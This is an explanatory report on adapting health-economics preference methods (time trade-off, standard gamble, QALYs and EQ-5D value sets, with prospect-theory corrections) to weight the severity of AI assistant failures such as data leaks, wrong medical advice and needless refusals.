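# Time trade-off, standard gamble and discrete-choice methods for setting severity weights on AI harms

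## What is a severity weight, and why look to health economics for one?

A severity weight is a number that expresses how bad one kind of failure is relative to another, so that counts of different failures can be added together. For about half a century, health economists have worked with similar weights for states of health. They get them by asking members of the public how many years of life they would give up to avoid a condition, or what risk of death they would accept to be rid of it. People who evaluate AI assistants have a similar need to add up different failures, but mostly lack such weights.

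An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It can fail by leaking someone's private data, giving wrong medical advice, or refusing a request it could have met without harm (a needless refusal). Suppose testers give two assistants the same 10,000 requests and count the failures (the numbers are invented).

| Failure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of private data | 2 | 12 |
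| Wrong medical advice | 10 | 30 |
| Needless refusal | 300 | 100 |
| Total | 312 | 142 |

B looks more than twice as good on the raw total, which counts a refused recipe the same as a leaked medical record. If a refusal counts as 1, a piece of wrong medical advice as 20 and a leak as 50, A scores 600 and B scores 1,300, where lower is better. With weights of 1, 5 and 10, the two tie at 370. Using the raw total is also a choice of weights, namely 1, 1 and 1. The ranking is the same under any weights only if one assistant has fewer failures of every kind. We can't count on that, because developers who make an assistant more cautious tend to make it refuse more.

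Agreeing on the order of the harms doesn't help much either, because the result depends on how far apart their weights are. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, leaks are still worst and refusals still mildest, but B again has the lower total, 196 to 326.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the psychologist Stevens (1946), whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* sorts scales by how their numbers can be transformed without losing information. Apart from numbers that serve only as labels, like those on football shirts, the paper describes three types of scale.

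An *ordinal* scale gives only the order of the items on it. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science*, runs from 1 for the softest mineral to 10 for the hardest, but the gap between 9 and 10 has no particular size. Any other set of numbers that keeps the same order would be equally valid. Medians are therefore meaningful on an ordinal scale, but means are not, because they depend on the size of the gaps.

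On an *interval* scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero point is arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. Replacing every value x with ax + b, where a > 0, gives an equally valid scale, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It makes sense to average values on an interval scale, but not to take their ratios.

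A *ratio* scale has a zero that means "none of it", as with length, mass or temperature in kelvins. The only way to rescale it is to multiply every value by the same positive constant. This keeps ratios the same, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

Severity weights for adding up failures need a ratio scale. An assistant's score is the sum, over all kinds of failure, of the count times the weight. Multiply the weights 1, 5 and 10 by any positive constant and the two assistants above still tie. Add 1 to each weight instead, and A scores 682 to B's 512. Nothing about the harms has changed; A simply has more failures for the extra 1 to attach to. The zero therefore has to mean "no harm at all". (One could also give the harmless answers a number. Both assistants had 10,000 requests, so an added constant would then raise both scores equally and cancel. But that is another way of making the harmless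 answer the reference point.)

Now take the common practice of labelling harms on five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The labels give an order. They don't say whether one catastrophe equals ten severe harms or ten thousand. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had experts spread 100 percentage points over five such levels for each of 24 risks, and among other results they report the mean level, for instance 3.49 out of 5 for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. A risk that is certain to turn out "substantial" has a mean of 3. So does a risk with even chances of "negligible" and "catastrophic". In the study's rubric substantial physical harm is 1 to 99 casualties, and catastrophic harm is more than a million deaths. The mean cannot tell these two risks apart, though few people would be indifferent between them. (Saeri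 and colleagues also publish the full distributions and the probability of catastrophe, which do not depend on the spacing of the levels.)

Stevens did not object to averaging ordinal numbers, since it often leads to fruitful results, and warned only that the averages go wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, think his typology is a poor guide to data analysis. That dispute matters less here because the steps are very unequal in a rubric whose levels run from a handful of casualties to a million deaths.

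Some AI evaluators only rank harms by severity. *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues for ordinal severity because annotators may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss but disagree about how much worse. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) gives each answer the severity of its worst fault, because "severity is ordinal, not additive". An answer with four grave faults therefore rates the same as an answer with one, unless faults are also counted separately. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark for medical AI, uses ratios instead, weighting mild, moderate and severe harms at 1 : 8 : 24. Its developers chose these weights by grid search to keep the ranking of models as stable as possible. That stability isn't evidence that anyone regards one severe harm as being as bad as 24 mild ones.

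### How health economists got a common unit

Medicine faced much the same situation. *Health outcomes in economic evaluation* (Whitehead and Ali, 2010) describes how a budget holder has to choose between treatments when one trial reports survival and another reports pressure ulcers and pain-free days. Health economists settled on the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, as a common measure.

Health economics starts with a *health state*, a short description of someone's health such as "moderate pain, some trouble walking". Each state gets a *utility weight* that reflects how desirable people find it, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. States that people consider worse than being dead get negative weights. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are the years lived in a state multiplied by its weight, so ten years at 0.6 make 6 QALYs. A treatment that raises the weight of those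 ten years to 0.8 adds 2 QALYs, the same as two extra years in full health. This gives a common unit for comparing a drug that relieves pain with one that prevents early death.

The scale has two fixed points, or *anchors*. Dead is 0, so the years after death add nothing, and a longer life can be weighed against a better one. Full health is 1, which sets the unit. Whitehead and Ali call this an interval scale, on which a move from 0.2 to 0.3 is worth as much as a move from 0.8 to 0.9. Differences on an interval scale have a true zero, so *losses* from full health can be compared as ratios. A year at 0.6 loses 0.4, twice as much as a year at 0.8, which loses 0.2. This loss, 1 minus the utility weight, is the nearest thing in health to a severity weight for an AI failure, because it is 0 when nothing is wrong and rises with severity.

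Adding QALYs across people also assumes that a QALY counts the same whoever gains or loses it. One person losing 0.5 QALYs then counts as much as five people losing 0.1 each. This assumption is a moral position that no survey of how people feel about pain can establish, and Whitehead and Ali list it among the disputed assumptions.

There are too many health conditions for economists to interview the public about each one, so they describe health states using a *descriptive system*, a fixed list of dimensions with a few levels each. The standard one is the EQ-5D, a questionnaire developed by the non-profit EuroQol foundation. Its five dimensions are mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, gives each dimension five levels, from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems or inability), which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible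 states. A patient's answers form a five-digit profile, such as 11111 for full health or 21231 for slight trouble walking, slight trouble with usual activities and moderate pain.

A *value set* turns the profile into a utility weight. It is a scoring table with a deduction for each level below full health on each dimension, according to the description accompanying *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) from ISPOR, the professional society for health economics. The numbers come from the public. In *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026) had a representative sample of adults value 102 of the states directly. According to the summary on ISPOR's website, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, 1,200 participants each valued ten states. A statistical model estimates values for the states that nobody valued.

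Patients describe their own health, and a sample of the public judges how much each described state matters. The work could be divided the same way for AI. Trained raters would describe an assistant's output on a fixed list of dimensions, and the description would be scored using a table derived from other people's preferences.

The choice of value set can greatly change the estimated benefit of the same treatment. Researchers in Sheffield revisited 39 past decisions on medicines, replacing the old UK value set, which rests on data from the early 1990s, with the new one. The average QALY gain from cancer drugs rose by 12.5%, while the gain from drugs that improve quality of life in other diseases without prolonging life fell by 37.5%. In the second group, the cost of gaining one QALY rose by a median of 59%, according to the *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) from NICE, the body that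 judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the National Health Service. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the new set puts higher values on poor health. If the value of a health state rises from 0.5 to 0.7, an extra year of life in that state gains 0.7 QALYs instead of 0.5, but curing it for a year gains only 0.3 instead of 0.5. Revising a value set for AI harms would probably have a similar effect, making some kinds of assistant look better and others worse.

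NICE uses the term "severity weighting" for multiplying a treatment's QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 when patients with the condition lose an especially large share of their future health. That is a rule about priority, applied after the valuation, and is unrelated to severity weights as this report uses the term.

Health economists sometimes ask people to mark each health state on a line from worst to best, called a visual analogue scale, often as a warm-up. Whitehead and Ali report that most consider this method inferior because respondents avoid the ends of the line and rate states instead of choosing between them. NICE's manuals likewise ask for a choice-based method. A choice makes the respondent give something up, and the thing given up supplies a unit, which a mark on a line or a five-level label lacks. In the *time trade-off*, respondents give up years of life; in the *standard gamble*, they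 give up safety from a risk of death. In a *discrete-choice experiment*, they choose repeatedly between described options, and a statistical model infers how much they value each feature.

### Severity, probability and the number of people affected

People can interpret the question "How bad is it when an assistant gives wrong medical advice?" in three ways. A respondent could be thinking of the severity of the harm if it occurs, such as what happens to a patient who takes the wrong dose. She could also be thinking of the probability of harm, which depends on how likely anyone is to take the dose without checking, or of the number of people affected, since thousands might ask the same thing.

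Expected harm is severity multiplied by the probability of harm and the number of people exposed. Suppose advice to take a dangerous dose has severity 100 for each person harmed, 500 people read it, and 1 in 50 of them is harmed. The expected harm is 100 × 0.02 × 500 = 1,000. A needless refusal with severity 1 that is certain to inconvenience 1,000 people also has an expected harm of 1,000, but a developer would respond to it very differently.

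An analyst can multiply the components together afterwards, but it is nearly impossible to separate them once a respondent has blended them. If a respondent has already rated the dangerous dose as less severe because most people would ask a pharmacist, multiplying her answer by 0.02 discounts for probability twice. The expert study by Saeri and colleagues shows how easily components get blended even in careful work. It elicits probability separately but defines its severity levels partly by death counts, so severity already includes the number of people affected. The researchers also concede that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. Their rubric places "authoritarian lock-in" alongside a million deaths, though they think it might belong nearer to a hundred million.

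Health valuation mostly avoids this problem because a health state describes one person who is certainly in it, and clinical trials supply the probabilities and the numbers of patients. For AI, the table above counts 30 answers that gave wrong medical advice, but nobody yet knows how many of them hurt anyone. If a severity weight covers only the harm itself, we need that number to convert counts of answers into amounts of harm.

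Can the kinds of trade-offs health economists use produce severity weights for AI assistants' outputs that we could defend to someone who disliked the resulting ranking? Health valuation also relies on features that AI harms may lack, such as a single patient, a duration, or death as a fixed point. What could replace them?

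## How does the time trade-off turn an answer into a weight?

In a time trade-off (TTO), a respondent says how many years in full health would be as good to her as a longer time in some worse state. The fewer healthy years she would accept, the worse the state must be.

In *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (2013), Janssen, Oppe and colleagues interviewed 121 people in Rotterdam to test the interview format that became the standard for the EQ-5D-5L. The respondent and a trained interviewer look at a screen that shows two lives as coloured bars. Life A is ten years in full health, Life B is ten years with the health problems listed in a box, and both end in death. The respondent practises on the example of living in a wheelchair and then values ten health states.

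Life B stays fixed at ten years in a wheelchair, and only the length of Life A, the healthy life, changes. The first offer is ten years of each, and anyone who has understood the task picks Life A. The second offer cuts Life A to zero, so the choice is between dying now and Life B. A respondent who would rather live is then offered five healthy years. In this example, she still prefers ten years in the wheelchair, and does so again when the offer rises to six. At seven she can't choose, and the search stops. Had she picked Life A at seven, the interviewer would have tried six and a half. The smallest step is six months, according to *Estimating an EQ-5D-3L Value Set for Romania Using Time Trade-Off*.

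Suppose a respondent finds seven years in full health as good as ten years in a wheelchair. The seven healthy years count as 7 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and the ten years in a wheelchair count as 10w, where w is the utility weight of that state. Setting the two equal gives 10w = 7, so w = 0.7. In general, the weight is x/t, where x is the number of healthy years at the point of indifference and t is the time in the worse state. The usual t is ten years, so the weight is x/10. Health economists call this method the *conventional* TTO.

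In Rotterdam, 95% of respondents found the task easy to understand, but 60% found it hard to say exactly where the two lives became equal. Respondents typically took seven steps and a little over a minute per state. The second decimal of any one person's weight is therefore somewhat doubtful.

### States worse than dead

Some respondents would rather die now than live ten years in the state. The conventional task has nothing more to ask them, because Life A can't be shorter than zero years and x/10 can't fall below 0. Older studies switched to a different question at this point, which Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013), in *Time trade-off*, describe. The respondent chose between immediate death and a life spent partly in the bad state and partly in full health. The interviewer varied the mix until this life seemed no better and no worse than dying. If x of the ten years are healthy,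 the life is worth (10 − x)w + x. Being dead is worth 0, so

w = −x / (10 − x).

Someone who needs five healthy years to make up for five years in the state gives it a weight of −1, and someone who needs nine to make up for one gives it −9. The smallest step in most of these studies was three months, so the most extreme possible answer was 9.75 healthy years to make up for a quarter of a year in the state, a weight of −39. One such answer can greatly lower a sample's mean. If nine people value a state at 0.5 and a tenth person values it at −39, the mean is −3.45.

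Researchers dealt with this by rescaling the negative answers to between 0 and −1. A common rule replaced each negative weight w with w/(1 − w), which turns −39 into −0.975 and −1 into −0.5. The mean in the example becomes 0.35.

But nothing in the answers supports the rule. A person who needs five healthy years to offset five bad ones is saying that a year in the state is as bad as a healthy year is good, which is a weight of −1. Rescaling it to −0.5 makes the state half as bad as she said. And because the positive weights are not rescaled, a gap of 0.1 below zero no longer means the same as a gap of 0.1 above it, but it must for us to add up QALYs. Janssen and colleagues call such rules arbitrary, and different studies used different ones.

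The *composite* TTO does without them. Everyone starts with the conventional task. Anyone who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the state moves on to a second task, the *lead-time* TTO, in which ten years of full health come before the ten years in the state. Life B now lasts twenty years, and Life A is still x years in full health. At the point of indifference x = 10 + 10w, so

w = (x − 10) / 10.

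Suppose a respondent judges four healthy years to be as good as ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state. She is giving up six healthy years to avoid the ten years in the state, so the weight is (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6.

She has only ten healthy years to give up, so the lowest possible weight is −1. The design sets this floor regardless of anyone's preferences, and with five years of lead time it would be −0.5. Some people would go lower. In *The use of composite time trade-off and discrete choice experiment methods*, participants thought aloud while they valued states of mental well-being, and one refused to live in the worst state however many healthy years came first. The interview can only record −1 for that participant. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, found that 13% of all answers were −1, so the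 mean weight of a terrible state probably understates how bad respondents think it is.

The ten years of lead time aren't included from the start for every state because, when EuroQol's researchers tried that, respondents gave up more time as the lead time increased, even for states that were clearly not severe.

With the composite version, mean weights in Rotterdam ran from 0.946 for slight trouble walking and nothing else (21111) down to −0.104 for 53555. State 55523 got 0.245. A person in that state cannot walk, wash, dress or carry on her usual activities, but has only slight pain and moderate anxiety or depression. State 11145 got 0.176, though a person in it has no trouble with any of those activities, because she has severe pain and extreme anxiety or depression. With 121 respondents, the gap between the two could easily be chance, but I doubt many doctors would have guessed that the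 weights would be so close.

### What the formulas assume

Both formulas rest on a model of how people value a stretch of life. Lipman and colleagues write it as U(Q, T) = H(Q) × L(T). The utility of spending T years in state Q is the weight of the state, H(Q), multiplied by the utility of living for T years, L(T). Full health has a weight of 1, so indifference between x healthy years and ten years in Q means that L(x) = H(Q) × L(10), and

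H(Q) = L(x) / L(10).

This reduces to x/10 if L(T) = T, meaning that every year counts equally. The model also assumes that the values of state and duration multiply, and that H(Q) doesn't depend on how long the state lasts. The lead-time task further assumes that ten healthy years beforehand don't change how bad the next ten are.

Suppose later years count for somewhat less, so that L(T) is T to the power 0.8. The answer "7 years" then gives 0.7 to the power 0.8, which is about 0.75 instead of 0.70. She gave up the last three years, which were worth less to her, so her sacrifice was smaller than it looked. For values below zero, the correction lowers the value. The lead-time formula becomes (L(x) − L(10)) / (L(20) − L(10)), and the answer "4 years" gives about −0.70 instead of −0.60. The same two answers now give losses from full health of 0.25 and 1.70 instead of 0.30 and 1.60, so the worse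 state is nearly seven times as bad as the milder one, up from about five times.

Lipman and colleagues measured how their Dutch respondents actually value years. They offered two lives of twenty years. One began with a spell of full health and ended with chronic back pain, and the other began with an equally long spell of back pain and ended in full health. They varied the length of the first spell until the respondent was indifferent. Someone who counts every year equally says ten years. Someone who says eight values the first eight years as much as the remaining twelve. By this measure 37% of the sample gave more weight to early years and 49% to later ones, and only 13% counted them equally. (Some of the 49% may simply like a story that gets better.)

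The two groups' effects on the mean weight roughly cancel out. Lang, Attema and Lipman (2023), in *The effect of duration and time preference on the gap*, corrected each answer for how the respondent valued early and late years, and the mean weights that adults gave for their own health moved by at most 0.02. Treating years as equal therefore seems tolerable for a population average, even though it misdescribes most of the people in it. The correction does not remove the separate error caused by loss aversion, a reluctance to give up years one already counts on.

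If the weight does not depend on duration, someone who would take 7 healthy years in place of 10 in a wheelchair should take 14 in place of 20. Health economists call this *constant proportional trade-off*, and the evidence on it is mixed. Attema and colleagues found that weights tended to fall as the time got longer, but they also found studies that showed the reverse. Lang and colleagues gave 151 British adults both a ten-year and a twenty-year version. Three of the four health states got almost the same mean weight in both, and the fourth rose from 0.45 to 0.51. *The time horizon matters* (Matza, Boye and colleagues, 2015) compared ten years with each respondent's remaining life expectancy, rounded to between 20 and 50 years. In its second sample, of 101 people, the longer period lowered the weight of moderate arthritis of the hip from 0.74 to 0.68 and that of severe arthritis from 0.39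 to 0.33.

The weight x/10 can be wrong even if people's answers pass this test. If L(T) is T to the power 0.8, people trade a constant proportion of their time, keeping 7 years out of 10 and 14 out of 20, but 0.70 is the wrong weight in both cases.

People could also bear some states for a year but not for ten. A single weight can't describe such a state, because the state adds value to a short life and subtracts it from a long one. Duration can also change which problems matter most. Versteegh, Attema and colleagues (2013), in *Time to tweak the TTO*, found that the relative importance of the EQ-5D dimensions shifted systematically with the time spent in the state. This makes it hard to use one table of deductions for both a brief illness and a lifelong one.

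### From about a hundred states to 3,125

*Developing the EQ-5D-5L Value Set for Uganda Using the 'Lite' Protocol* describes the standard interview design for the EQ-5D-5L, which uses 86 health states in ten blocks of ten. Every block contains the worst state, 55555, one state with a single slight problem, and eight states that appear in no other block. A thousand respondents value one block each, so most states get about a hundred answers and 55555 gets a thousand.

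A regression then estimates the deductions in the value set. The simplest model has 20 deductions, one for each of the four levels below "no problems" on each of the five dimensions. The weight of a state is 1 minus the deductions that apply to it. The regression finds the 20 deductions that bring the predicted weights closest to the 10,000 answers. It can separate the deductions for pain from those for immobility because the states in the interviews combine the two in different ways.

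Suppose the deductions are 0.05 for slight trouble walking, 0.04 for slight trouble with usual activities and 0.07 for moderate pain (the numbers are invented). The state 21231, which has these three problems and no others, then gets a value of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, even if no one valued that state directly. This would save just as much work for AI outputs, since a rubric with six dimensions of four levels has 4,096 combinations but needs only 18 deductions.

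This model assumes that problems add up, so severe pain changes the weight by the same amount whether or not the person can walk. Analysts can add terms for particular combinations, but they need data to estimate each one. The choice of which states to ask about also affects the weights. Attema and colleagues warn that predictions depend more heavily on the model when they go beyond the range of the interviewed states, which is a good reason to include 55555. They also cite work in which adding the states most common among patients changed the modelled weights.

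The standard interview also includes a discrete-choice experiment, but *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* lists the Netherlands, Canada, Korea, Uruguay and Japan as having used only TTO answers in the final model.

### People who won't give up any time

For mild states, many respondents refuse to give up any time, so the formula returns a weight of exactly 1, the same as full health. Health economists call these respondents *non-traders*, and their number depends heavily on the state. In *Willingness to pay for one quality-adjusted life year in Iran*, 72% of respondents would trade nothing to avoid allergic rhinitis (hay fever and similar allergies), against 3% for a spinal cord injury. In *Acute and chronic impact of cardiovascular events on health state utilities*, 97% would give up time to avoid an acute stroke, but only 51% would do so to avoid the chronic phase of acute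 coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks.

A respondent may refuse to trade any time for several reasons. She may think the state is no worse than ordinary life, as some participants in the think-aloud study did. She may object to the exercise. She may put a very high value on staying alive. In *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?*, Stalmeier and Roudijk (2024) cite five research centres that found that people who care more about prolonging life trade less. Or she may be willing to give up some time, but less than the smallest step offered. Someone who would give up two weeks out of ten years to be rid of hay fever has a weight of about 0.996, but an interviewer using half-year steps has to record either 1 or 0.95.

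Some analysts drop non-traders, the people who refuse to give up any length of life in exchange for better health. Attema and colleagues think this is a mistake when people refuse to trade because they value life so highly. People with less education also refuse more often, so dropping non-traders would skew the sample.

The method misses real preferences here, because Matza and colleagues also asked their respondents to rate the same states from 0 to 100. In their first sample of 80 people, 97.5% rated mild arthritis above moderate arthritis. In the ten-year TTO, which moved in whole-year steps, only 32.5% gave mild arthritis the higher weight, and the rest gave the two states the same weight. When some of these respondents traded from their full life expectancy, the share rose to 54.3%. The steps grew in proportion (four years out of forty, for example), so a finer grid can't explain the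 improvement. People may find it easier to give up years that are a long way off.

A mean can obscure how few respondents account for a small loss. In Rotterdam, the median weight for slight trouble walking was 1.00, so at least half the respondents gave up no time. The mean loss of 0.054 came entirely from the others.

This is a serious problem for severity weights because we need ratios between losses, and a half-year step changes the loss for a slight harm by a much larger proportion than the loss for a grave one. Moving an answer from 5 years to 4.5 raises the loss by a tenth, from 0.50 to 0.55. Moving it from 9.5 years to 9 doubles the loss, from 0.05 to 0.10, and moving it from 9.5 to 10 reduces the loss to zero.

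Many failures of AI assistants are slight. The smallest step in a typical TTO interview is half a year of life, and hardly anyone would give up that much to avoid a needless refusal, so refusals would get a severity of 0. In the example with two assistants, A's 300 refusals would then add nothing to its total. A also leaks less data and gives less wrong medical advice than B, so the size of the smallest step would decide the comparison in A's favor, whatever the other weights were.

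Researchers who study short illnesses have run into the same difficulty. *Health-related quality of life anticipated with different management strategies* deals with fevers in children whose cancer treatment has weakened their defences against infection. In pilot interviews, respondents could not make sense of the ordinary TTO for something so brief, so the researchers asked them how much of the remaining lifetime they would give up to switch from one treatment plan to another, starting with a single day. A day is a much finer step than six months, but it is still a lot of life to give up to avoid having an AI refuse a recipe request.

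## How does the standard gamble work, and why does it disagree with the time trade-off?

A standard gamble (SG) measures how great a risk of death a respondent would accept to be rid of a health problem. Suppose she has moderate back pain that will last for the rest of her life. A treatment would restore her to full health with probability p and otherwise kill her at once. The interviewer varies p until she can't choose between taking the treatment and keeping the pain. The utility weight of moderate back pain is then p. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *The Corrective Approach*, give the example of people who would accept a 10% risk of death but no more, which makes the weight 0.9. People would take a bigger risk to escape a worse state, so that state gets a lower weight.

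The method comes from expected utility theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. In this theory, the value of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability. Let U be the weight of back pain and L(T) the utility of living for T more years. Keeping the pain is worth U × L(T). The treatment gives T years in full health with probability p and death, which is worth 0, with probability 1 − p. At the point of indifference,

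U × L(T) = p × L(T) + (1 − p) × 0,

so U = p. L(T) cancels because she would live equally long with the pain or in full health. It therefore doesn't matter whether she cares as much about her last years as about her next ones. In a time trade-off (TTO), the two lives differ in length and L doesn't cancel.

According to Krabbe's *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* (2013), the SG was for years the gold standard of health valuation, but people systematically violate expected utility theory. They have difficulty with probabilities and may dislike taking risks. Two people who find back pain equally unpleasant can give different SG answers because one of them hates to gamble, and her pain is then scored as milder. Torrance and colleagues developed the TTO as an alternative that is simpler to administer.

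### Chained gambles for mild and temporary states

*A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (2025) used a *chained* SG, which replaces death with an intermediate state, to estimate weights for seizures in people with brain tumours. An ordinary SG would have asked respondents to weigh a state lasting one day against dying immediately, and hardly anyone would risk death to avoid a single bad day.

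Call the mild state j and the intermediate state i. In one gamble, the respondent chooses between j for certain and a treatment that gives full health with probability p and state i otherwise. In another gamble, she values i against full health and death in the ordinary way. Expected utility theory then gives

U(j) = p + (1 − p) × U(i).

If she is indifferent at p = 0.9 and state i has a weight of 0.6, the weight of j is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96.

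The formula is easier to understand as losses from full health. State i is a loss of 0.4, and she would accept a one-in-ten chance of it to avoid j, so j is a loss of a tenth of 0.4, or 0.04. Chaining makes the scale finer for mild states, because a change of one percentage point in p moves a directly elicited weight by 0.01 but this chained weight by only 0.004. *A survey of population-based utility scores for cervical cancer prevention* chained nine temporary states to early-stage cervical cancer, partly to keep the answers from bunching at the top of the scale.

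By Torrance's rule, the intermediate state should be worse than every state the researchers want to value, but no worse than death. The seizure researchers chose 45433, a state with a weight of 0.100 in which a person can't wash or dress and has severe trouble walking. With such a bad state, a change of one percentage point in p still moves the chained weight by 0.009, so the scale is hardly finer than in an ordinary SG, although the question is easier to take seriously.

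Any error in the weight of state i carries over to every state chained to it. If U(i) is estimated at 0.6 but is really 0.5, all the chained losses should be a quarter larger. Correcting the error doesn't change the ratios between the chained losses, because each is a fraction of the same loss, but it does change their ratios to any loss valued directly against death.

Chaining doesn't remove the question about death either, since someone still has to value the intermediate state against death. *Using Time Trade-Off Methods to Elicit Short-Term Utilities Associated with Treatments* describes a trial in which 20 people did a chained version of the TTO. The researchers had to exclude two of them because one did not want to value the intermediate state and the other would not trade it against death.

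### Why the standard gamble gives higher weights

If expected utility theory described people's choices correctly and every year of life counted equally, the SG and the TTO would give the same weight. In practice, SG weights are usually higher. In 2002 the health economist Bleichrodt proposed an explanation based on *prospect theory*, an account of how people choose by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and a loss matters more to them than an equal gain (*loss aversion*). They also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones (*probability weighting*).

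As Lipman and colleagues explain the argument, the reference point in both methods is the life in poor health, which stays fixed while the interviewer varies the alternative. In a TTO, the respondent loses years and gains quality of life. In an SG, she may either gain quality of life or die. Loss aversion makes her give up fewer years in the TTO and accept less risk of death in the SG, so both weights come out too high.

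Probability weighting affects only the SG. A 10% chance of death feels larger than 10%, and a 90% chance of full health feels smaller than 90%, so a respondent accepts less risk than her dislike of the state would justify. Only the TTO is affected by how people value early years relative to later ones. If later years count for less, x/10 puts the weight too low.

| Departure from the simple model | Weight from TTO | Weight from SG |
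|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | too high | too high |
| Probability weighting | no effect | usually too high |
| Later years count for less | too low | no effect |
| Later years count for more | too high | no effect |

The size of these effects can be worked out. Let λ stand for loss aversion, so that at λ = 2 a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain. Someone who lives in a state with weight U and takes the gamble may gain 1 − U or lose U. She is indifferent when the two balance, with the loss multiplied by λ:

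w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U.

Here w⁺ and w⁻ turn the stated probabilities of gains and losses into the importance she gives them. Solving for U gives the corrected weight:

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)).

Suppose she is indifferent at p = 0.75, takes probabilities at face value and has λ = 2. The corrected weight is 0.75 / (0.75 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.60, whereas an ordinary SG would give 0.75.

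The same reasoning works for the TTO. If she values ten years in the state the same as x healthy years, she gains 1 − U in each of x years and loses U in each of the other 10 − x. If every year counts equally, the corrected weight is x / (x + λ(10 − x)). An answer of 7.5 years then gives 7.5 / (7.5 + 2 × 2.5) = 0.60, again down from 0.75.

The two corrections for loss aversion are identical, so loss aversion can't explain the gap by itself. It lowers both weights by the same rule, so a respondent whose SG weight was higher than her TTO weight before the correction still has a higher one afterwards. Probability weighting and the value of later years must explain the difference.

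Prospect theory also implies that chained and direct gambles will give different weights, whereas under expected utility theory they should give the same one. Take a mild state whose true weight is 0.96, an intermediate state whose true weight is 0.60, and a respondent who has a loss-aversion coefficient of λ = 2 and does not distort probabilities. A direct gamble against death gives the mild state a weight of about 0.980, which implies half its true severity. If only losing years of life triggers loss aversion, as Lipman and colleagues assume in their formulas, the chained gamble gives 0.975. If falling into the intermediate state also feels like a loss, it gives 0.987. The chained weight can therefore be higher or lower than the direct one, depending on what the respondent regards as a loss. In this example, both methods understate the mild state's severity.

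### A test with 97 students

In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) tested Bleichrodt's explanation by measuring all three departures in the same people. Their sample was 97 students in Rotterdam, after they excluded two who would not give up any years of life. The students imagined they had lived in perfect health until 50 and then fallen ill, with 20 years left to live. They valued three health states using both TTO and SG. The mildest, 21211, involves slight trouble with walking and usual activities. In 31221, the trouble with walking is moderate and there is also slight pain. In 32341, the pain is severe, the trouble with usual activities is also moderate, and there is slight trouble with washing or dressing.

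A separate set of questions measured each student's loss aversion, probability weighting and valuation of gained and lost years. In the later paper, Lipman and colleagues give an example of the questions on loss aversion. Someone is indifferent between her expected lifespan and a gamble with equal chances of gaining five years and losing three, so the possible gain and loss offset each other. An even chance of gaining five years is as good to her as two extra years for certain, and an even chance of losing three is as bad as losing one year for certain. Gaining two years is therefore as good for her as losing one is bad, so her loss aversion, λ, is 2.

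In the 2019 experiment, the median λ was also 2. About 72% of the students were loss averse, 15% were neutral, and 13% cared more about gains than losses. The typical student distorted probabilities only mildly. If the respondent who is indifferent at p = 0.75 also distorts probabilities to the median degree, her corrected weight falls from 0.60 to about 0.57.

Lipman and colleagues then used each student's own measurements to correct that student's answers in two ways. The *nonparametric* correction joins the student's measured points with straight lines, and the *parametric* correction fits a smooth curve of a standard shape to them. The table shows the mean weights.

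| State | TTO | SG | TTO, nonparametric | SG, nonparametric | TTO, parametric | SG, parametric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21211 | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 0.506 | 0.496 | 0.598 |
| 31221 | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.442 | 0.456 | 0.449 | 0.558 |
| 32341 | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.279 | 0.319 | 0.295 | 0.387 |

The SG gave a significantly higher weight to every state before the nonparametric correction, but none of the differences was significant afterwards. The remaining gap is only 0.014 for the two milder states. For the worst state it is 0.039, nearly a third of the original gap, and 97 people may be too few to establish a difference of that size.

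The researchers also made each correction separately. Correcting for loss aversion alone lowered the weight of the mildest state from 0.665 to 0.537 in the TTO and from 0.750 to 0.630 in the SG, which widened the gap slightly, as expected from the algebra. Correcting for the value of years alone lowered the TTO weight to 0.611, which also widened the gap. Correcting for probability weighting alone closed the gap by lowering the SG weight to 0.643.

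So the results supported Bleichrodt's conclusion but contradicted part of his explanation. His account can explain low TTO weights by supposing that people value the last years of life less. The students instead minded the first few lost years most and each further one less, so giving up a few years was a bigger sacrifice than the number of years suggests. Attema, Brouwer and L'Haridon had found the opposite pattern for lost years in *Prospect theory in the health domain* (2013). With that pattern, correcting the TTO would raise its weights and narrow the gap with the standard gamble.

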